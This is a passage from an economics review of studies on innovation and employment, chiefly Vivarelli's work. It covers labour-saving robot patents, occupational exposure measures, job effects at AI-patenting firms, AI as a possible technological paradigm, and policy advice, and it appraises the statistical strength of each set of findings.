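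The patent study does not establish that there are no job gains outside high-tech manufacturing, though it is often summarised that way. Its coefficient for services is larger than the 0.048 for manufacturing as a whole, but less certain. Service companies patent little, so patents probably miss much of their innovation, and the gains from R&D in the 2012 study support this explanation. The evidence for no gains is stronger in low-tech manufacturing, where the coefficient is almost zero. But the gap between the high-tech and low-tech coefficients is 0.079 with a standard error of about 0.045, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

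Most studies find that new products create jobs, but the findings on process innovation are mixed. Harrison and colleagues (2014) found that in France, Germany, Britain and Spain process innovation tended to displace workers and product innovation created jobs. But Hall, Lotti and Mairesse (2008), in *Employment, Innovation and Productivity*, found no sign of displacement from process innovation in Italian manufacturing between 1995 and 2003. Lachenmaier and Rottmann (2011) found that process innovation created more jobs than product innovation in German manufacturing companies. Process innovation may create jobs by cutting a company's costs, which can help it sell more.

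The effect of purchased machinery on jobs seems to depend mostly on whether it adds capacity or replaces older equipment. This would explain why machinery was associated with job losses during Italy's restructuring in the 1980s and with a small gain in the 2005 study.

A new robot, though, is a product innovation for the company that makes it and a process innovation for the factory that buys it, so R&D and machinery can't be treated as separate technologies, one good for jobs and the other bad. Dosi and colleagues give the example of agriculture, where tractors, fertilisers and harvesters were new products for their makers while farm employment collapsed. In their data the average user industry employs 184,000 people and the average supplier industry 81,000, so a small percentage loss among users can cancel a larger percentage gain among suppliers.

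### Rivals, growing companies and missing users

An innovating company may create jobs by taking sales from its rivals. Suppose two companies each make 100 units with 100 workers. One of them finds a way to use 10% less labour per unit and takes 20 units of sales from the other. It now makes 120 units with 108 workers, while its rival makes 80 units with 80 workers. The innovator has gained eight jobs, but the industry has lost 12.

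Including output in the equation solves part of this problem. A company that makes 120 units would normally need 120 workers, so the equation would correctly show that the innovation saved labour. Van Roy and colleagues use this argument to defend the 2005 result. But the equation still omits the 20 jobs lost at the rival. It also omits any jobs from sales to new customers, because it compares companies at the same level of output. The innovation coefficient therefore does not measure the total effect on jobs, even within the innovating company.

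The main advantage of the study by Dosi and colleagues is that its industry data cover innovators and their rivals together. It found weaker job gains from R&D than company studies did. That would be expected if some of the jobs in company studies came from competitors, although the two kinds of study also differ in their measures and periods. The study still cannot show job losses at rivals in other industries or outside Europe.

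The best-known evidence comes from Greenan and Guellec (2000), who studied 15,186 French manufacturing companies between 1986 and 1990, but accounts of their industry-level findings conflict. Van Roy and colleagues report that innovating companies created more jobs than others, but that the overall effect was negative at industry level, where only new products created jobs. *Employment, Innovation and Productivity* reports that the study found more job creation in innovating industries as well as in innovating companies.

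Successful companies may also innovate more and hire more without one causing the other. GMM-SYS accounts for permanent differences in size between companies, and the three-year gap between patents and jobs makes it less likely that hiring explains the patents. But GMM-SYS assumes that a company's permanent qualities do not affect how fast it changes from year to year. If good management makes a company more inventive and also helps it grow faster for a decade, some of that growth will look like an effect of innovation. A company may also patent or buy machines because it already expects to expand.

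Tests only partly support the method. In the patent study, a standard test rejected the earlier values that Van Roy and colleagues used as predictors. They point out that this test rejects too often in very large samples. The same model passed in random samples a tenth of the size, but smaller samples also make real faults harder to detect.

Missing companies are a more serious problem for the patent study than for the others. Process innovations account for only 20–30% of patents, because companies can keep them secret or buy them already built into machines. A sample of patent holders therefore includes many inventors of labour-saving equipment but few of the companies that only use it. The industry study covers those users, but only through its rough measure of replacement.

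### How the results compare with the wider literature

*Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022), an independent systematic review, covers 127 studies of technology and employment in developed countries, published between 1988 and April 2021 and selected from 8,748 search results. Of the studies that estimated the net effect on employment, 29% found a gain, 18% found a loss and 18% were inconclusive. In the remaining 35%, the effect depended on factors such as the technology, industry or type of worker.

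Their findings on innovation broadly match Vivarelli's. New products mostly created jobs, while the evidence on new processes was mixed. Only three of the 12 innovation studies that looked for displacement clearly found it, compared with 13 of 15 studies of robots. One of the three was the Italian study of 1996. But the other two, by Cirillo (2017) and by Dachs and colleagues (2017), reported stronger effects in high-tech industries, which is hard to reconcile with the view that innovation is safest for jobs in those industries.

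Hötte and colleagues conclude that job creation typically more than offsets displacement, and that fears of mass technological unemployment have lacked an empirical basis so far. They base this conclusion on a count of studies, in which 69 supported displacement, 64 supported the creation of new jobs linked to the technology, and 23 supported gains through higher real incomes. Small and large studies count equally, and a study could count as evidence of job creation if demand rose for just one group of workers. The totals therefore do not show that more jobs appeared than disappeared, and Hötte and colleagues are careful not to claim a positive net effect.

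The more recent review by Montobbio and colleagues also found that the effect on jobs depends on the kind of innovation. Vivarelli co-wrote that review and it draws partly on his studies, so it is not an independent check.

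## Studies of robot and AI patents, and his policy advice

Since 2020 Vivarelli has used the text of patents to study automation, first for robots and then for AI. A patent application shows early on what an inventor wants a machine to do. Employment figures reflect the machine only after companies have bought it and started using it, and by then much else has changed too.

Most earlier research on robots relied on counts of the robots installed in each industry. In *Robots and the Origin of Their Labour-Saving Impact*, Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues (2020) objected that such counts do not show who invents robots or why. They suspected that inventors had always tried to save labour, and cited Marx's remark that strikes in England regularly led to new machines. The self-acting mule, for example, replaced cotton spinners who were in revolt.

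### How the team found labour-saving patents

A labour-saving patent is one whose text says the invention reduces the need for human work. Vivarelli, Montobbio, Staccioli and Virgillito began with all 3,557,435 applications to the US patent office from 2009 to 2018 and narrowed them down in three steps.

1. They picked out the robot patents. Of these, 10,929 had one of 174 official codes for robots, and another 18,860 used the word "robot" at least ten times. Patents that mention robots only once or twice are often about something else, such as a golf ball that a robot hits in a test.
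2. A program searched these 29,789 patents for sentences that combined a verb such as "reduce" or "replace", a noun such as "labour" or "worker", and a second noun such as "cost" or "time". It flagged 1,666 patents.
3. The researchers read the flagged sentences and rejected 390 patents. The remaining 1,276 make up 4.3% of all robot patents.

The number of robot patents roughly tripled over the decade, but the share that were labour-saving showed no clear trend. This fits the view that saving labour is an old and steady aim of inventors. The researchers also checked that the result did not come from the writing habits of a few patent lawyers. More than 450 firms and agents handled the patents, and none handled more than 37.

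Montobbio and colleagues acknowledge that the true share is probably higher, because an inventor can design a robot to replace workers without saying so. But they may also have kept some patents that don't belong. One example they quote is only a general statement that many industries use automated systems to cut labour costs or raise productivity, and doesn't describe what the invention itself does.

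The team traced the patents to 408 companies. Boeing held the most, with 45, all related to building aircraft. Amazon and the delivery company UPS were also among the largest holders, with patents on sorting and routing packages and on delivery drones. The journal version, *Robots and the origin of their labour-saving impact* (2022), concludes that the holders are mainly companies that use robots, though the 15 largest also include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa. This matters for jobs because a robot a company develops for its own warehouse is a process innovation.

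To see what kinds of work the inventors had in mind, the researchers used a statistical method that sorts texts into topics by their shared words. Transport, storage and packaging was more than twice as prominent in labour-saving patents as in robot patents generally. Medical diagnosis and therapy was also over-represented, as was a topic with words such as "learn" and "predict". Surgery was under-represented, probably because surgical robots usually help surgeons rather than replace them.

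### Which jobs are most exposed?

The next step was to link the patents to occupations. Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues (2023), in *Labour-saving automation*, compared the official definitions of 671 classes of technology with 19,231 work tasks listed in O*NET, an American database of occupations. They scored each pair by the words the two texts share:

similarity = Σ *x*ₜ*y*ₜ / (√Σ*x*ₜ² × √Σ*y*ₜ²)

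Here *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ are the weights of word *t* in the two texts. The weight is zero if the word is absent and otherwise log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of texts and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word found in one text out of 1,000 therefore has about ten times the weight of a word found in half of them. The definition of the class for coffee and tea scores 0.81 against the task of preparing and serving drinks, and 0.01 against the task of operating lathes and other machines, with which it shares only the root "mill".

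The researchers then gave more weight to the classes that appear most often in labour-saving patents and added up the scores for each task. They combined the task scores into a score for each of 923 occupations, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones, and rescaled the results from 0 to 1. The most exposed occupations were industrial truck and tractor operators, machinery maintenance workers, machine feeders and hand packers.

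The most exposed tenth of occupations employed about 12.6 million people, or 8.6% of American employees. Montobbio and colleagues chose this cut-off because exposure rises steeply above it, and they describe these workers as at risk of replacement. The number of workers depends mainly on the cut-off, since any tenth of occupations will employ roughly a tenth of workers unless the occupations are unusually large or small.

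Matching by words also produces some odd results. The task with the tenth-highest score is coordinating the voltages and "transmission loads" of power lines, presumably because many robot patents are about lifting physical loads. Giving people information about community health services ranks thirteenth. When the researchers used the full text of the patents instead of the class definitions, the top occupations were different and included robotics engineers and technicians. They take this as a sign that their main method separates the workers whom robots replace from those who build robots. The difference also shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of text.

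The exposed occupations tend to be badly paid. An occupation scoring 0.1 higher on the exposure scale paid about 2.4% less in 2019, and its employment had grown by about ten percentage points less since 1999. The link with pay is surprising, since companies save more by automating expensive work, but earlier automation may already have held these wages down. The patents cannot fully explain the slower growth, because half of the 20-year period came before the first of them.

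Occupations exposed to labour-saving inventions don't always lose jobs. Transport and warehouse occupations have grown as a share of American employment despite their high exposure. Amazon holds many of the patents meant to replace such workers, yet it has become the country's second-largest employer. Montobbio and colleagues conclude that growing demand can outweigh the effect of these inventions, at least for a time.

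### Jobs in companies that patent AI

Vivarelli, Damioli, Van Roy and Vertesy studied the companies that develop AI. In their slides for a March 2021 seminar, *May AI revolution be labour-friendly?*, they complained that economists had looked almost only at the users of robots, mainly car factories. They instead studied the companies that sell robots and AI as new products.

Their first article on this, *AI technologies and employment* (2023), found a positive effect on jobs in more than 3,500 companies that patented AI inventions between 2000 and 2016. *Drivers of employment dynamics of AI innovators* (2024), by Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, extended the sample to 4,184 companies over the same years. They estimated a labour demand equation with separate terms for AI patents and other patents.

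The coefficient on AI patents was 0.023. The researchers added one to each year's patent count before taking logarithms, so a company that goes from no AI patents to one has about 1.6% more employees that year (0.023 × ln 2 = 0.016), or 16 more in a company of 1,000. If it keeps filing one AI patent a year, the long-run gain is about 2.9%. Other patents had almost the same coefficient, 0.022.

The researchers then divided the companies in three ways. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if AI patents had no effect.

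| Companies | Coefficient on AI patents | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Services | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| Manufacturing | 0.012 | 0.421 |
| Founded after 1990 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Founded before 1990 | 0.009 | 0.610 |
| Specialised in AI | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Not specialised in AI | 0.016 | 0.449 |

Damioli and colleagues conclude that only service companies and younger companies gain, and that companies specialised in AI gain more. The table supports this only weakly. The gap between services and manufacturing is 0.021, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.025, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The differences in the other two comparisons could also easily be due to chance. The gap between services and manufacturing is clearer when the researchers measure patent quality by the number of patent offices at which a company applied, but it still falls short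 of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

South Korean companies make up 41% of the sample and American ones only 6%, because the database covers the United States poorly. The researchers found AI patents by searching for keywords such as "robot", "virtual reality" and "internet of things", so some of the inventions have little to do with AI as most people understand it.

The main limit of these studies is that they cover companies that develop AI but not those that only buy it, so they cannot show what happens to clerks at a bank that installs AI software. Some of the developers' new jobs may also displace jobs at rival companies, a problem with all such company data. The researchers warn that hiring data scientists at AI developers would hardly make up for the jobs that factories lose to robots.

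### Is AI a new technological paradigm?

Economists who study innovation often divide history into technological paradigms, such as steam power, mass production, and information and communication technology (ICT). In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI is starting another. They studied 23,915 companies, universities and other organisations that applied for AI patents between 2000 and 2016, looking for four signs that had accompanied new paradigms in the past.

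A new paradigm should spread beyond the industries where it began. The core ICT industries filed about half of AI patents in the early 2000s and about 35% by the mid-2010s, while the share from service industries outside ICT rose from about 12% to 36%. This shift is the most direct evidence that AI was becoming a technology for the whole economy.

It should also upset the ranking of innovators. The 50 most active organisations filed about half of all AI patents in the early 2000s and less than 30% by the mid-2010s. Part of this decline occurred because more organisations were patenting AI. Their number rose from 804 in 2000 to 5,531 in 2016, so the top 50 went from 6% of them to less than 1%. But the ranking also became less stable. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next fell from about 0.3 to below 0.1, while for the same organisations' other patents it stayed near 0.85.

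Newcomers played a growing part in AI patenting, as expected. The share of AI patentees filing their first AI patent rose from about 55% in 2006 to almost 70% in the mid-2010s, and their average age when they did so fell from 19 years to 12. By 2016, organisations founded since 2000 were filing 55% of AI patents.

Finally, the technology should make other inventions easier. Organisations filed an average of 24.4 other patents in the three years before their first AI patent and 43.6 in the three years after it, an increase of 79%. In the sample as a whole, such patents typically grew by 5.9% over three years. This is the weakest of the four tests, because an organisation expanding its research will probably file more patents of every kind. Damioli and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proper comparison group.

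Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues concluded in their 2024 working paper that AI may bring about a new paradigm. The published version, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (2025), added a second possibility, "a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, since a big change within ICT could also have spread to other industries and attracted young companies.

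### Evidence from the age of language models

The AI data in all these studies end in 2016, a year before Google researchers published the design behind today's large language models and six years before the release of ChatGPT, so some of the patterns may have changed. The 2024 working paper notes that AI needs a lot of capital, which may favour large companies over the newcomers of the 2010s.

Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the early evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. They report that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%. On freelancing websites, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50%, while demand for AI-related work rose. In Denmark, by contrast, the economic effects were smaller than 1%.

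These results mostly concern the users of AI, whom Vivarelli's company studies leave out, so they don't contradict the job gains that he and his co-authors found. AI developers could be hiring more people while their customers hire fewer beginners. The review does not settle the net effect on jobs, partly because few of the studies it covers look at job creation.

Robot patents are aimed mostly at low-paid manual work, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that exposure to AI is greatest in well-paid occupations. They put the share of jobs highly exposed to AI at 5.5% in rich countries and 0.4% in poor ones. Generative AI may at first threaten jobs more in rich countries, whereas Vivarelli had expected new technology to threaten them more in developing countries. Poor countries could still lose work they do for customers abroad.

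### Policy advice

Vivarelli's advice follows from his distinction between new products and new processes. He advises governments to encourage innovation that creates jobs and to help people who lose work to labour-saving innovation. In the 2024 study of AI developers, he and his co-authors recommend support for new and emerging sectors. They suggest that their results might justify larger subsidies for companies already fully engaged in patenting AI.

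The case for these subsidies is rather weak. It rests on job gains being larger at companies specialised in AI than at others, a difference that may be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it does not show that a subsidy would lead to more hiring. His earlier proposal to support selected founders has the same weakness. The products of a subsidised AI company may also remove jobs at the companies that buy them.

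Damioli and colleagues therefore recommend combining the subsidies with safety nets and active labour market policies, such as retraining and help with finding work. This part of the advice is better justified because it does not depend on whether AI creates more jobs than it destroys. Workers who lose their jobs gain little from new ones in a different occupation and country.

The robot study with Montobbio, Staccioli and Virgillito could help governments decide where to direct this support. The most exposed occupations account for 4% to 11% of employment across American states, with high shares in the old industrial region around the Great Lakes and in parts of the South. Montobbio and colleagues suggest combining their measure with data on health risks at work, so that governments can tell when a robot takes over a dangerous task. But a programme based only on robot patents would miss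 many of the young office workers whom generative AI seems to affect.

Education has been part of his advice since 2006, when he and Lee recommended spending on it. He also discussed it in *AI, Innovation, and the Future of Work*, a podcast interview with Alessandro Braga that covers policy and career advice for students. The case for education as protection against technology is less simple than it was in 2006. The 2023 review he co-wrote found that new technology does not always favour skilled workers, and the fall in junior hiring at American companies that adopted AI affected graduates too.
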